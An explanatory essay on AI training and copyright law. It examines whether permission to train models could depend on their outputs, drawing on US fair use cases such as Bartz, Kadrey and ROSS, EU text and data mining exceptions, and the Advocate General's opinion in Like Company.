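# Making Permission to Train AI Models Depend on Their Outputs

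## What would it mean for permission to train to depend on outputs?

Developers train generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, on very large collections of text, pictures and other material. Much of that material belongs to somebody, some of it describes real people, and a little of it explains how to do dangerous things. Most rules about training determine whether a developer may use the material at all. An output condition instead allows training only if the finished model stays within a limit on what it may produce.

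A hypothetical developer copies a newspaper's archive, trains a model on it and puts the model into a chatbot. After eight months without a problem, a user asks about an old scandal, and the chatbot returns the newspaper's article on it nearly word for word. Whether that output bears on the lawfulness of the training depends on the kind of rule the developer was working under.

### How training works and where it copies

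A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its outputs. The weights start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" to explain how training adjusts them. Training software has the model predict each word (strictly, each token, which is a word or piece of a word) from the words before it, compares the prediction with Austen's word, and shifts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more likely after "there are few". The software repeats this for the rest of the passage and then for a vast number of others. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen data, which is known as post-training or fine-tuning.

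The developer in the newspaper case makes copies long before the chatbot answers anyone. It downloads the archive, converts and filters the files, and moves them to fast storage. During training, the computer loads articles into memory in batches. The U.S. Copyright Office says that building the dataset clearly involves the copyright owner's right of reproduction, even if the developer later deletes the files. This view comes from a study that the Office has issued only as a pre-publication version. In mid-2026, the law firm Lowenstein still treated formal publication as a future event.

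It is harder to determine what training leaves in the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "moon". That reflects a general pattern that no single document supplied. A model has memorised training data when its weights store the data in a form that allows it to be reproduced. In that case, one continuation from the training data has a far higher probability than the alternatives. When Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always took the most likely next token, the model produced verbatim text from the first Harry Potter book.

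Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann write in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that all generative models memorise some of their training data. They treat the difference between memorising and ordinary learning as one of degree, since a pattern can be anywhere from very abstract to very specific. The known percentages are small but can still amount to a lot of text. Meta pointed the Copyright Office to a study in which one model had memorised about one percent of a training set of more than 200 million documents. The amount memorised seems to depend on the size of the model and on duplicates and unusual passages in the data. An agency story that appears in six versions in the newspaper's archive is probably more likely to be memorised than a routine report that appears once.

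Even the people who train a model usually cannot locate a given text in its weights. They test for memorisation by extraction, which means prompting the model to reproduce its training data. A successful extraction is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because another prompt might have worked.

The developer of a commercial chatbot can add an output filter, software that checks the model's outputs and blocks or changes some of them before the user sees them, so the weights may hold an article that no customer ever receives. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question so that the model can draw on them in its answer. If a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, for example, Anthropic's assistant Claude can generate search queries, receive the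 full text of several news articles and answer from those. Retrieval also involves copying, but the copying happens when the user asks the question and doesn't change the weights. So the article in the ninth month could have come from the weights, from retrieval or from text the user pasted in, and it is evidence about training only if it came from the weights.

Some developers give up this control by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month of 2025. An output filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect what those copies produce.

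### Why a developer needs permission

Copyright is the most familiar reason. The newspaper owns the right to reproduce its articles, so a developer needs a licence or an exception to copy them. In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a doctrine under which courts weigh four statutory factors to decide whether unlicensed copying is allowed. The European Union's text and data mining exception permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out.

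A contract can forbid uses that copyright law allows. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) cites an American case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, where an appeals court enforced a licence restricting telephone listings to consumer use even though copyright did not protect the listings. A newspaper can likewise ban automated copying in its website's terms. If the archive names living people, a developer in Europe also needs a legal basis under data protection law to process their personal data.

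Safety law regulates AI models much more than the data used to train them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, with additional duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. India went further in March 2024, when its technology ministry asked platforms to get government permission before deploying "under-tested" models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. Neither rule made permission to train depend on outputs. Still, such rules respond to a real concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

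### Limits on inputs, payment and output liability

Three other arrangements are easy to mistake for output conditions.

Limits on inputs concern the data and how the developer obtained it. Under the European exception for commercial data mining, as described in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025), the developer must have lawful access to a work, must respect a machine-readable opt-out such as an entry in a website's robots.txt file, and may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. (Stober and Dornis doubt that the exception covers generative training at all.) An inspector could check all of this without running the model. Whether the developer broke the rule by ignoring the newspaper's opt-out therefore does not depend on what the model outputs, including the article in the ninth month.

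Payment is independent of both. The newspaper might charge a large sum for training rights and set no limit on outputs, or charge nothing and set a strict limit.

Output liability is legal responsibility for a harmful output, and it doesn't affect whether the training was lawful. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, recommended something close to this to the British government. It proposed letting developers train broadly while giving creators stronger rights to challenge outputs that closely resemble their works. This would regulate outputs, but it isn't an output condition, because a developer whose model copied an article would owe damages without losing its permission to have trained. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) divides a developer's legal exposure into two questions, how the law treats the training and whether an output copies protected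 expression. An output condition makes the legal treatment of training depend on whether an output copies protected expression.

### Prior conditions, continuing conditions and retrospective tests

Output conditions differ in when someone has to show that the model complies. Under a prior condition, the developer must show before training starts that it can meet the condition. A continuing condition applies for as long as the model is in use, and the permission ends if the developer fails to meet it. Under a retrospective test, a court or regulator decides later, partly from the outputs, whether the training was lawful. Actual rules can mix these types, but the comparison below takes each in its plain form and shows who has to prove what, with output liability included for contrast.

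| | Before training | While the model is in use | Once there is a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output liability alone | Nobody proves anything | Nobody proves anything | The newspaper proves that the output copies its article |
| Prior condition | The developer proves that the model will stay within the limit | Nobody proves anything further | The newspaper proves that the developer's evidence was false or incomplete |
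| Continuing condition | The developer accepts the limit | The developer proves compliance, if the terms require reports or audits | The newspaper proves a breach |
| Retrospective test | Nobody proves anything | Nobody proves anything, though a careful developer keeps records | The newspaper proves copying; under fair use, the developer proves that the copying was lawful |

Duties that apply early do not always depend on a model's outputs. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) coded forty legal and policy documents and contrasted EU duties, which all providers document in advance, with American rules that are "precise but fragmentary" and arrive only after litigation. The main European duties in that comparison, the copyright policy and the summary of training content, both concern inputs.

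### The article in the ninth month

With output liability alone, the newspaper can sue over the article and perhaps obtain damages and an order to block it. It is less clear who would pay. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann sketch one regime that holds users responsible if they make some external use of a copied output, and protects the provider unless it geared the service to infringement. They concede that this might be unfair to a user who received copied text through no fault of their own, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) adds that users have no feasible, general way to tell whether an output infringes. Under another regime they sketch, the newspaper gives its catalogue to the provider, which must then block matching outputs. Under either regime, the training stays lawful, the model stays in service, and any other articles in the weights create no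 liability until the model outputs them.

Under a prior condition, the developer had to persuade the newspaper or a regulator before training. It had no finished model to test, so it relied on evidence such as trials with a smaller model and a description of the output filter. Suppose the trials extracted nothing and the newspaper agreed. If the condition required only a convincing demonstration, the developer has met it. The article then shows that the forecast was wrong, but the permission still stands and the newspaper has to rely on output liability. If the developer hid a bad trial or misdescribed the filter, however, it never met the condition.

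A continuing condition gives the newspaper much more. The newspaper let the developer train on the understanding that the model would not output its articles, so the permission ends now that the model has output one. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, use of the model was lawful for the first eight months but is unlawful from now on. Almost everything depends on how the condition is drafted. One article might be enough to end the permission, or the parties might have agreed on a rate of such outputs that would end it. The terms may or may not count an article that a user obtained by pasting in its opening paragraph and trying five hundred times, and they may give the developer thirty days to fix the model. A developer that had released the model with open weights would be in a worse position because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a corrected version does not recall or alter the copies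 other people already have.

Under a retrospective test, nobody gave permission. The developer trained because it believed the law allowed it, the newspaper sues after the ninth month, and a judge decides, possibly years later, whether the original copying was lawful. The article is one piece of evidence, along with how many articles the model outputs, how hard a user has to try to get them, and what the developer did to prevent it. The Copyright Office thinks that guardrails (filters and similar safeguards) that actually prevent infringing outputs make the amount copied, one of the four fair use factors, weigh less heavily against the developer. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) raises the possibility that if someone later finds a way round the guardrails, protection that once supported a finding of fair use may no longer be good enough, and the developer may have to keep improving it. The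 retrospective test would then start to resemble a continuing condition with unwritten terms.

### Training first, facts later

Under all three forms, the developer spends its money and fixes the weights before the facts that bear on whether it was entitled to do so are available. Kochetkov connects AI copyright with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its consequences are hard to predict, but hard to change by the time they are clear. Removing one work's influence from a trained model's weights remains an unsolved research problem, according to Lee and colleagues, and the safest alternative, retraining from scratch, is often too expensive to do even once and unworkable for every new complaint. Releasing the weights makes the problem worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks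 as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove.

Other people also partly control the late facts. Users choose the prompts, and the Copyright Office notes that they can bypass or degrade guardrails on purpose and sometimes by accident. A company that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. In the newspaper case, whether what the developer did at the start was legal may depend on what a user types in the ninth month.

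Utsunomiya and colleagues reject the idea that outputs could matter in this way. On their account, infringement is complete at the moment of unauthorised copying, so no later filter or repair can cure it, just as returning stolen goods does not undo a theft. This counts against a developer who trains without permission and hopes that clean outputs will justify it afterwards. The argument is weaker against a continuing condition in a licence, because a newspaper that agreed to the training has authorised the copying, so there is no infringement to cure. They also assume that unlicensed training infringes, which is in dispute, and courts disagree on whether training and output are separate acts. If they are separate, an article that appears in the output in the ninth month could not make lawful copying unlawful either.

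## When do United States courts judge training by what the model produces?

In the United States, courts decide after training has taken place whether it was fair use, and a judge may consider what the finished model produces.

### Where outputs enter the four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out the four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Under this factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new instead of standing in for the original. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work. A novel, for example, gets stronger protection than a factual report. The third is how much of the work the defendant used. The fourth is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

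Congress wrote these factors in 1976, and none of them mentions outputs, but a model's outputs can affect three of them. Under the first factor, outputs help show what purpose the training served. Under the third, some judges consider how much of a work the outputs make available to the public more important than how much the developer copied. Under the fourth, outputs may replace the work or compete with it. Outputs don't affect the second factor, because it concerns the work itself.

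*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) did more than any other precedent to bring outputs into the analysis. Google had scanned more than 20 million whole books from libraries, without the authors' permission, so that people could search the text. A user who searched for a word saw at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page, and repeating the search brought up the same ones. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. It showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a snippet might be all the reader wanted. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks searching and recovered at most 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces.

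The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the scanning was fair use. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the third factor depends less on how much Google copied than on how much it showed the public that could substitute for the book. The limits on snippets also helped Google on the fourth factor, because few people would spend weeks searching to read a sixth of a book in random order.

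Google's outputs did contain copied text, since every snippet was an exact quotation, but the snippets were too short and scattered to replace the books. The court also judged the service as Google actually ran it. A version that displayed whole chapters would have required the same scanning, but Google would have had a much weaker defence.

### Bartz: memorised books behind a filter

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within two days of each other in June 2025. The first ruling came in the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in which three authors sued Anthropic, Claude's developer, for copying their books.

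Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors suing Anthropic claimed, that each finished model kept compressed copies of their books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. But Anthropic had put software around the model that filtered users' prompts and the model's answers, and the authors did not allege that any user had ever received an infringing copy from Claude. Alsup compared this software with Google's limits on snippets. He called the training "quintessentially transformative", and he included any copies inside the model that training reasonably required.

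The limit that mattered in *Bartz* applied to the service, and the weights could hold whole books. This helps a developer that runs its own model behind its own filter, but it helps the developer of an open-weight model much less.

There was little evidence that the filter worked. The authors challenged only the inputs and did not contest the filter, so neither side had much reason to test the outputs. Alsup did not estimate how often the filter failed. Music publishers were meanwhile suing the same company, alleging that Claude had reproduced their song lyrics.

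Alsup also wrote that if the outputs had infringed, the authors would have "a different case", and that they could bring one if the outputs ever became infringing. He didn't say whether such a case would decide only liability for the outputs or would also reopen the question of whether the training was fair. The comparison with Google Books gives some support to reopening it, since Alsup used the limits on outputs to help explain why the copying was transformative. But he never wrote that a finding of fair use could lapse.

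Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and held that it was not fair use, whatever the models later produced. In a passage that he said he did not need for his decision, he also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. The parties later settled for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

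### Kadrey: fifty words from each book

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models, and Meta too had taken books from pirate libraries. Because Meta releases Llama's weights, a filter on its own servers would have been weak evidence of what users could obtain. Experts tested the model itself with prompts designed to make it reproduce its training data, and they never got more than about fifty words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of those books to matter.

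This is better evidence than Alsup had, because someone tried to extract the text. But it covers only the books of thirteen authors. Lemley and Cooper extracted Harry Potter text from a Llama model, and J.K. Rowling was not one of the plaintiffs. Another author could sue over the same family of models and present very different evidence.

Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that his ruling established only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had failed to gather evidence for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. He thought the right argument was that Llama would flood the market with competing books.

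### Works that copy nothing

Lawyers call this argument market dilution. A model trained on romance novels lets people produce new ones far faster than a novelist can write them. Even if the new novels copy no sentence, character or plot from the old ones, readers will buy fewer of the old ones if enough new ones go on sale, and the authors whose books the model trained on will lose income. Chhabria thought that this harm counts under the fourth factor and would often defeat fair use, and that dilution could substantially shrink the market for typical romance or spy novels. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs, however, had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it.

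Alsup had rejected the same argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and said copyright law does not protect anyone from that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

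Even a perfect filter against copying can't answer the dilution argument. Suppose people use a model to write 10,000 gardening guides in a month, and thirty of them contain passages from a guide in the training data. The filter blocks those thirty, but the other 9,970 still go on sale and dilute the market. Training a model to memorise nothing fails for the same reason. To reduce dilution, the developer would have to limit which kinds of work the model writes, or how many, and customers may be paying for exactly those works. The developer could also pay the authors, which would compensate them for the dilution without reducing it.

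Critics say the dilution theory stretches copyright too far. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) sets out the position of Authors Alliance, a group that wants fair use to protect learning, research and creative reuse. The group considers the theory novel and in conflict with copyright principles and precedents, and it warns that courts would later apply the rule to other technologies. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. Each author's share of the harm is hard to identify. If a developer removed one novelist's books from a very large training set, the model would probably write romances about as well as before, and its romances would still flood the market. But Sag accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution"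 may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances.

The dispute is about how to read the fourth factor. Its wording favours Chhabria, because it covers the effect of the use on the market without requiring that the effect come through copied text. The U.S. Copyright Office took this view in its May 2025 study, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory. The critics have support from the rest of copyright law, under which a person who reads a hundred romance novels and then writes a hundred original ones owes nothing to the earlier authors, even if they lose sales.

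### ROSS: clean outputs, unfair training

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it as the first AI-training copyright case that a US appeals court has decided. ROSS lost even though its product showed users no protected text.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Nobody owns the court opinions on it, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of an opinion's points of law, and link each one to the passage it summarises. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in ordinary language and return relevant passages from opinions.

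The search engine first had to learn which passages answer which questions. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains how ROSS taught it:

1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions.
2. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.
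3. They labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program on them to recognise which passages answer a question well.

The trial judge reviewed a batch of 2,830 headnotes and found that the memo writers had copied 2,243 of them so closely that no reasonable juror could deny it. ROSS's customers never saw any of the headnotes. The search engine returned excerpts from a collection of about ten million copyright-free judicial opinions and generated no text of its own.

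ROSS based its appeal on what its search engine produced. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ROSS asked the court whether fair use protects the internal use of headnotes to train a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

The three judges held that it did not. On the first factor, as Brinsa recounts, ROSS argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS used them only inside its training process. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, then considered the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The judges called this "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had weakened its argument at the hearing, where, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, it conceded that the two products were the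 same to a user "at some level".

ROSS also relied on Google Books. The judges answered that Google had built a tool for searching books rather than reading them, which could even lead people to buy them, while ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. Another line of cases lets software companies copy code when they need to reach its unprotected functions and make programs work together. ROSS had no such need, because its writers could have drafted their questions from the free opinions. They used headnotes because it was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

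The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, since the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third factor, ROSS pointed out that it had taken a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges counted each headnote as a complete work and thought ROSS had taken more than it needed. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

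An output filter would not have helped ROSS, because its search engine had no infringing outputs to block. The judges did consider the outputs, but they cared about what the outputs did for customers. The decision gives the dilution argument some support, since an appeals court has now counted market harm from a product that showed users nothing it had copied. That support is limited because ROSS built one substitute for one service, and a court can trace that harm far more easily than the effect of thousands of unrelated novels.

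### How far ROSS reaches

The court kept the ruling narrow. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI. No one disputed the evidence that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. According to Brinsa, the judges also left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a court's exact words. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

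*Bartz* and *ROSS* can both be right about purpose. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup distinguished the trial court's ruling against ROSS because ROSS had trained a tool for finding judicial opinions to compete with another such tool. He thought a program trained on legal texts to write new ones would be a better comparison for Claude.

They are harder to reconcile on whether the copying was necessary. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or without any books, by spending more on things such as staff writers. An author could now argue that Anthropic copied because it was easier, which the Third Circuit does not accept as a justification. Anthropic would answer that the Third Circuit said this about a use with almost no new purpose, whereas Alsup found the purpose of its training transformative.

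Interest groups have read the decision in opposite ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. If it covered the headnotes, ROSS would have won without needing fair use, but that would not revive the argument that clean outputs make training fair. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, presents the court's reasoning as a threat to developers of generative models.

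Whether Madigan is right will probably depend on how broadly a court describes a model's purpose. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a newspaper's archive and the filter blocks every copied article. The developer looks a lot like ROSS if the judge says that the newspaper and the chatbot both exist to tell people about current events. But a judge could also say that the newspaper reports events and the chatbot generates text on any subject, which makes the developer look more like Anthropic. The Third Circuit did not have to decide how broadly to describe the purposes of ROSS and Westlaw, because the two did the same thing on almost any description.

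ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It also had until 3 November to ask the Third Circuit for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

### What guardrails are worth

The Copyright Office gives developers credit for effective guardrails under the third factor, much as Google got credit for its limits on snippets. On the first factor, the Office considers how a developer deploys the model as well as what the model can do, so a system that only analyses documents is in a better position than one that writes competing novels. But the Office also accepts the dilution argument, so in its view a developer with excellent guardrails could still lose on the fourth factor.

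One practical argument for giving guardrails this credit is that developers then have more reason to spend money on them. By the time of the lawsuit, a developer cannot undo the copying, but it can still change what users receive. However, the developer could weaken a filter after winning, so a court may want some assurance that the filter will stay in place.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics, the music publishers and Anthropic dealt with outputs by agreement. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved a deal under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. The deal restricted outputs without making the lawfulness of the training depend on them. In March 2025 Lee refused the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training new models on their lyrics during the lawsuit, but she did not decide whether such training was fair use.

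### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The parties dispute the outputs much more in the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued both companies that December. A dozen such cases were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. The *Times* alleges that OpenAI's models reproduced its articles nearly verbatim. OpenAI replied in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results.

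In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. By 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the state of the case, he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not ruled. He must follow the Second Circuit's decision in *Google Books* because his court is in that circuit. He may also find *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *ROSS* persuasive, though they don't bind him.

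In an outside brief that bears directly on the alleged copies of *Times* articles, Sag argues that judges should measure transformativeness by outputs "under realistic conditions". If Stein agrees, a copied article would carry little weight when it appears only after thousands of contrived prompts, and much more when it appears in answer to an ordinary question. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its own brief that training serves no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not settle the matter anyway. It also distinguishes Google Books, says that OpenAI and Microsoft are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and points to existing markets for training licences. If a judge accepted all of this, outputs free of copied text would answer only one of several objections to the training.

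The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defence, which Mike Masnick of Techdirt discussed on 8 September. Masnick distrusts the department's motives but agrees with its legal analysis. He fears that a ruling against OpenAI would also endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and research that relies on text and data mining. Other parts of the government are less favourable to developers. The Copyright Office, for example, supports the dilution argument. The Justice Department's view also doesn't bind judges. ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to a statement by the department. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters, which won the case, denied that the statement helped ROSS.

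### Are clean outputs necessary, sufficient or only helpful?

The results of the four main cases do not track how much protected text reached the public.

| Case | Protected text that users could get | Purpose (first factor) | Market effect (fourth factor) | Was the copying fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Books | Scattered snippets, at most 16 percent of a book | For Google | For Google | Yes |
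| *Bartz*, training copies | None that the authors alleged | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Yes |
| *Kadrey* | About fifty words of a book at most | For Meta | For Meta, for lack of evidence | Yes |
| *ROSS* | None | Against ROSS | Against ROSS | No |

A developer can lose on fair use even if its model's outputs don't copy protected work. ROSS's outputs didn't, but it lost because of its product's purpose. No one alleged that Anthropic's outputs did, but it still lost on its pirated library. Judge Chhabria would let authors defeat fair use with evidence that a model's outputs dilute the market for their works, even if the model never copied a sentence.

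They are not strictly necessary either, since Google showed users exact quotations. The Third Circuit's April 2026 decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* goes further. UpCodes republished technical standards that governments had incorporated into building codes. Sterne Kessler reports that the judges thought this verbatim copying was likely fair use, because UpCodes served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is and the standards' owner had not proved harm to its market. UpCodes did not train a model on the standards, so the case shows only that copying in an output does not automatically rule out fair use.

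A developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be unwise to rely much on that. It is not disseminating public law, and both judges who ruled for such developers in 2025 relied on the absence of substantial copying in the outputs. If a chatbot regularly gave users whole articles in answer to ordinary questions, the developer would lose its best comparison with Google Books and would find it hard to deny that its product replaces the newspaper. Fair use sets no numerical limit on copied outputs, but in practice mostly clean outputs may be close to necessary for this kind of model, although a single article in the ninth month probably would not decide the case.

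## How do Europe, Britain and Japan connect training and outputs?

American courts consider outputs when they ask what purpose the copying served and how it affected the market. Japan in 2018 and the European Union in 2019 instead passed specific copyright exceptions for the automated analysis of works. Both exceptions predate ChatGPT and neither mentions what a trained model may produce, so judges and officials have had to work out whether outputs matter. Britain's exception for such analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works there to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

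### The European exception

The EU's Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining. One covers scientific research and the other covers any other purpose, and rightholders can opt out only of the second, according to the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars. Commercial developers rely on the second exception, Article 4.

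The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this definition fairly well, because a model learns patterns in how words follow one another. Critics object that a generative model also learns how authors phrase things and then produces new text, which goes beyond generating information about the works.

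Article 4's express conditions all concern inputs, so even a model that recites the newspaper's whole archive would not by itself breach them.

### The three-step test

Article 7(2) of the same directive may make outputs relevant again to whether the mining exceptions cover training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* calls it a "backdoor" for declaring those exceptions inapplicable. The article subjects the exceptions to the three-step test, a rule from international copyright law that limits what exceptions a country may create. An exception may apply only in certain special cases. It may not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, meaning the ways owners ordinarily earn money from it or plausibly could in the future. It also may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)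 don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, explains that a court takes the steps in that order.

Suppose the developer's chatbot answers questions about local news so well that the newspaper's subscribers cancel. The newspaper could argue at the second step that the training conflicts with how it normally earns money, and at the third that the loss is unreasonable. If a judge agreed, Article 4 would not cover the training, and the developer would have copied the archive without permission from the start. The three-step test would then apply retrospectively, much like the fourth fair use factor. The newspaper could also base its case on the licence fees it would have charged for the archive, without mentioning outputs.

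If a court applies the three-step test to the exception as a whole, one developer's outputs hardly matter. If it applies the test to particular kinds of copying, it could keep the exception for models that rarely reproduce their training data and refuse it for those that often do. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, relied partly on the test when it refused to let a Dutch exception for private copying cover copies made from pirated sources. That case was about inputs, but the court did use the test to exclude one kind of copying from an exception.

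Scholars disagree on how much the test restricts training. The IPKat post argues that no exception could cover all AI training. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the test, applied rigorously, would restrict training more than most people in the debate acknowledge. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, stresses that an owner has to show that the harm is unreasonable and that the interest is legitimate. Wyczik thinks this takes economic analysis of each case rather than legal opinions.

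### Like Company and the dolphins

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice came from Hungary. The publisher Like Company, which runs free, ad-supported news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, for conduct between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on Article 15 of the directive, which gives press publishers a newer right to control certain online uses of their publications, and did not claim copyright in its articles.

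*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini added details that were not in it. It described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, although a pool of that size would hold nearly twice as much. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt.

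On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, gave his opinion on the case. Advocates General advise the Court independently before its judges decide. He advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discussed training for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 generally permits it.

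KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes two limits that Szpunar placed on this permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google's own opt-out setting, and thinks that even a sentence in a website's terms of use could count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Both limits concern inputs, so Anthropic's and Meta's downloads from pirate libraries would apparently violate the first, even if their models' outputs infringed no copyright.

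The three-step test is another way that outputs might defeat the exception. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, applies it and finds a special case, no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar recognises an existing market for training licences (point 122) and expects free training to reduce licensing revenue (point 135). Both points help rightholders, but Szpunar also writes that individual licensing would be costly to arrange (point 137) and that copyright does not protect against competition as such (point 130). The point about competition resembles Judge Alsup's answer to the dilution argument in *Bartz*. If the Court adopts it, European authors will find it hard to defeat the exception by showing that a model's original works compete with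 theirs.

Szpunar's conclusion is a general rule, however, and he warns that later cases may lead him to refine some of his views on the hypothetical questions. A court could agree with him about training in general and still rule differently on a model that often reproduces its training data.

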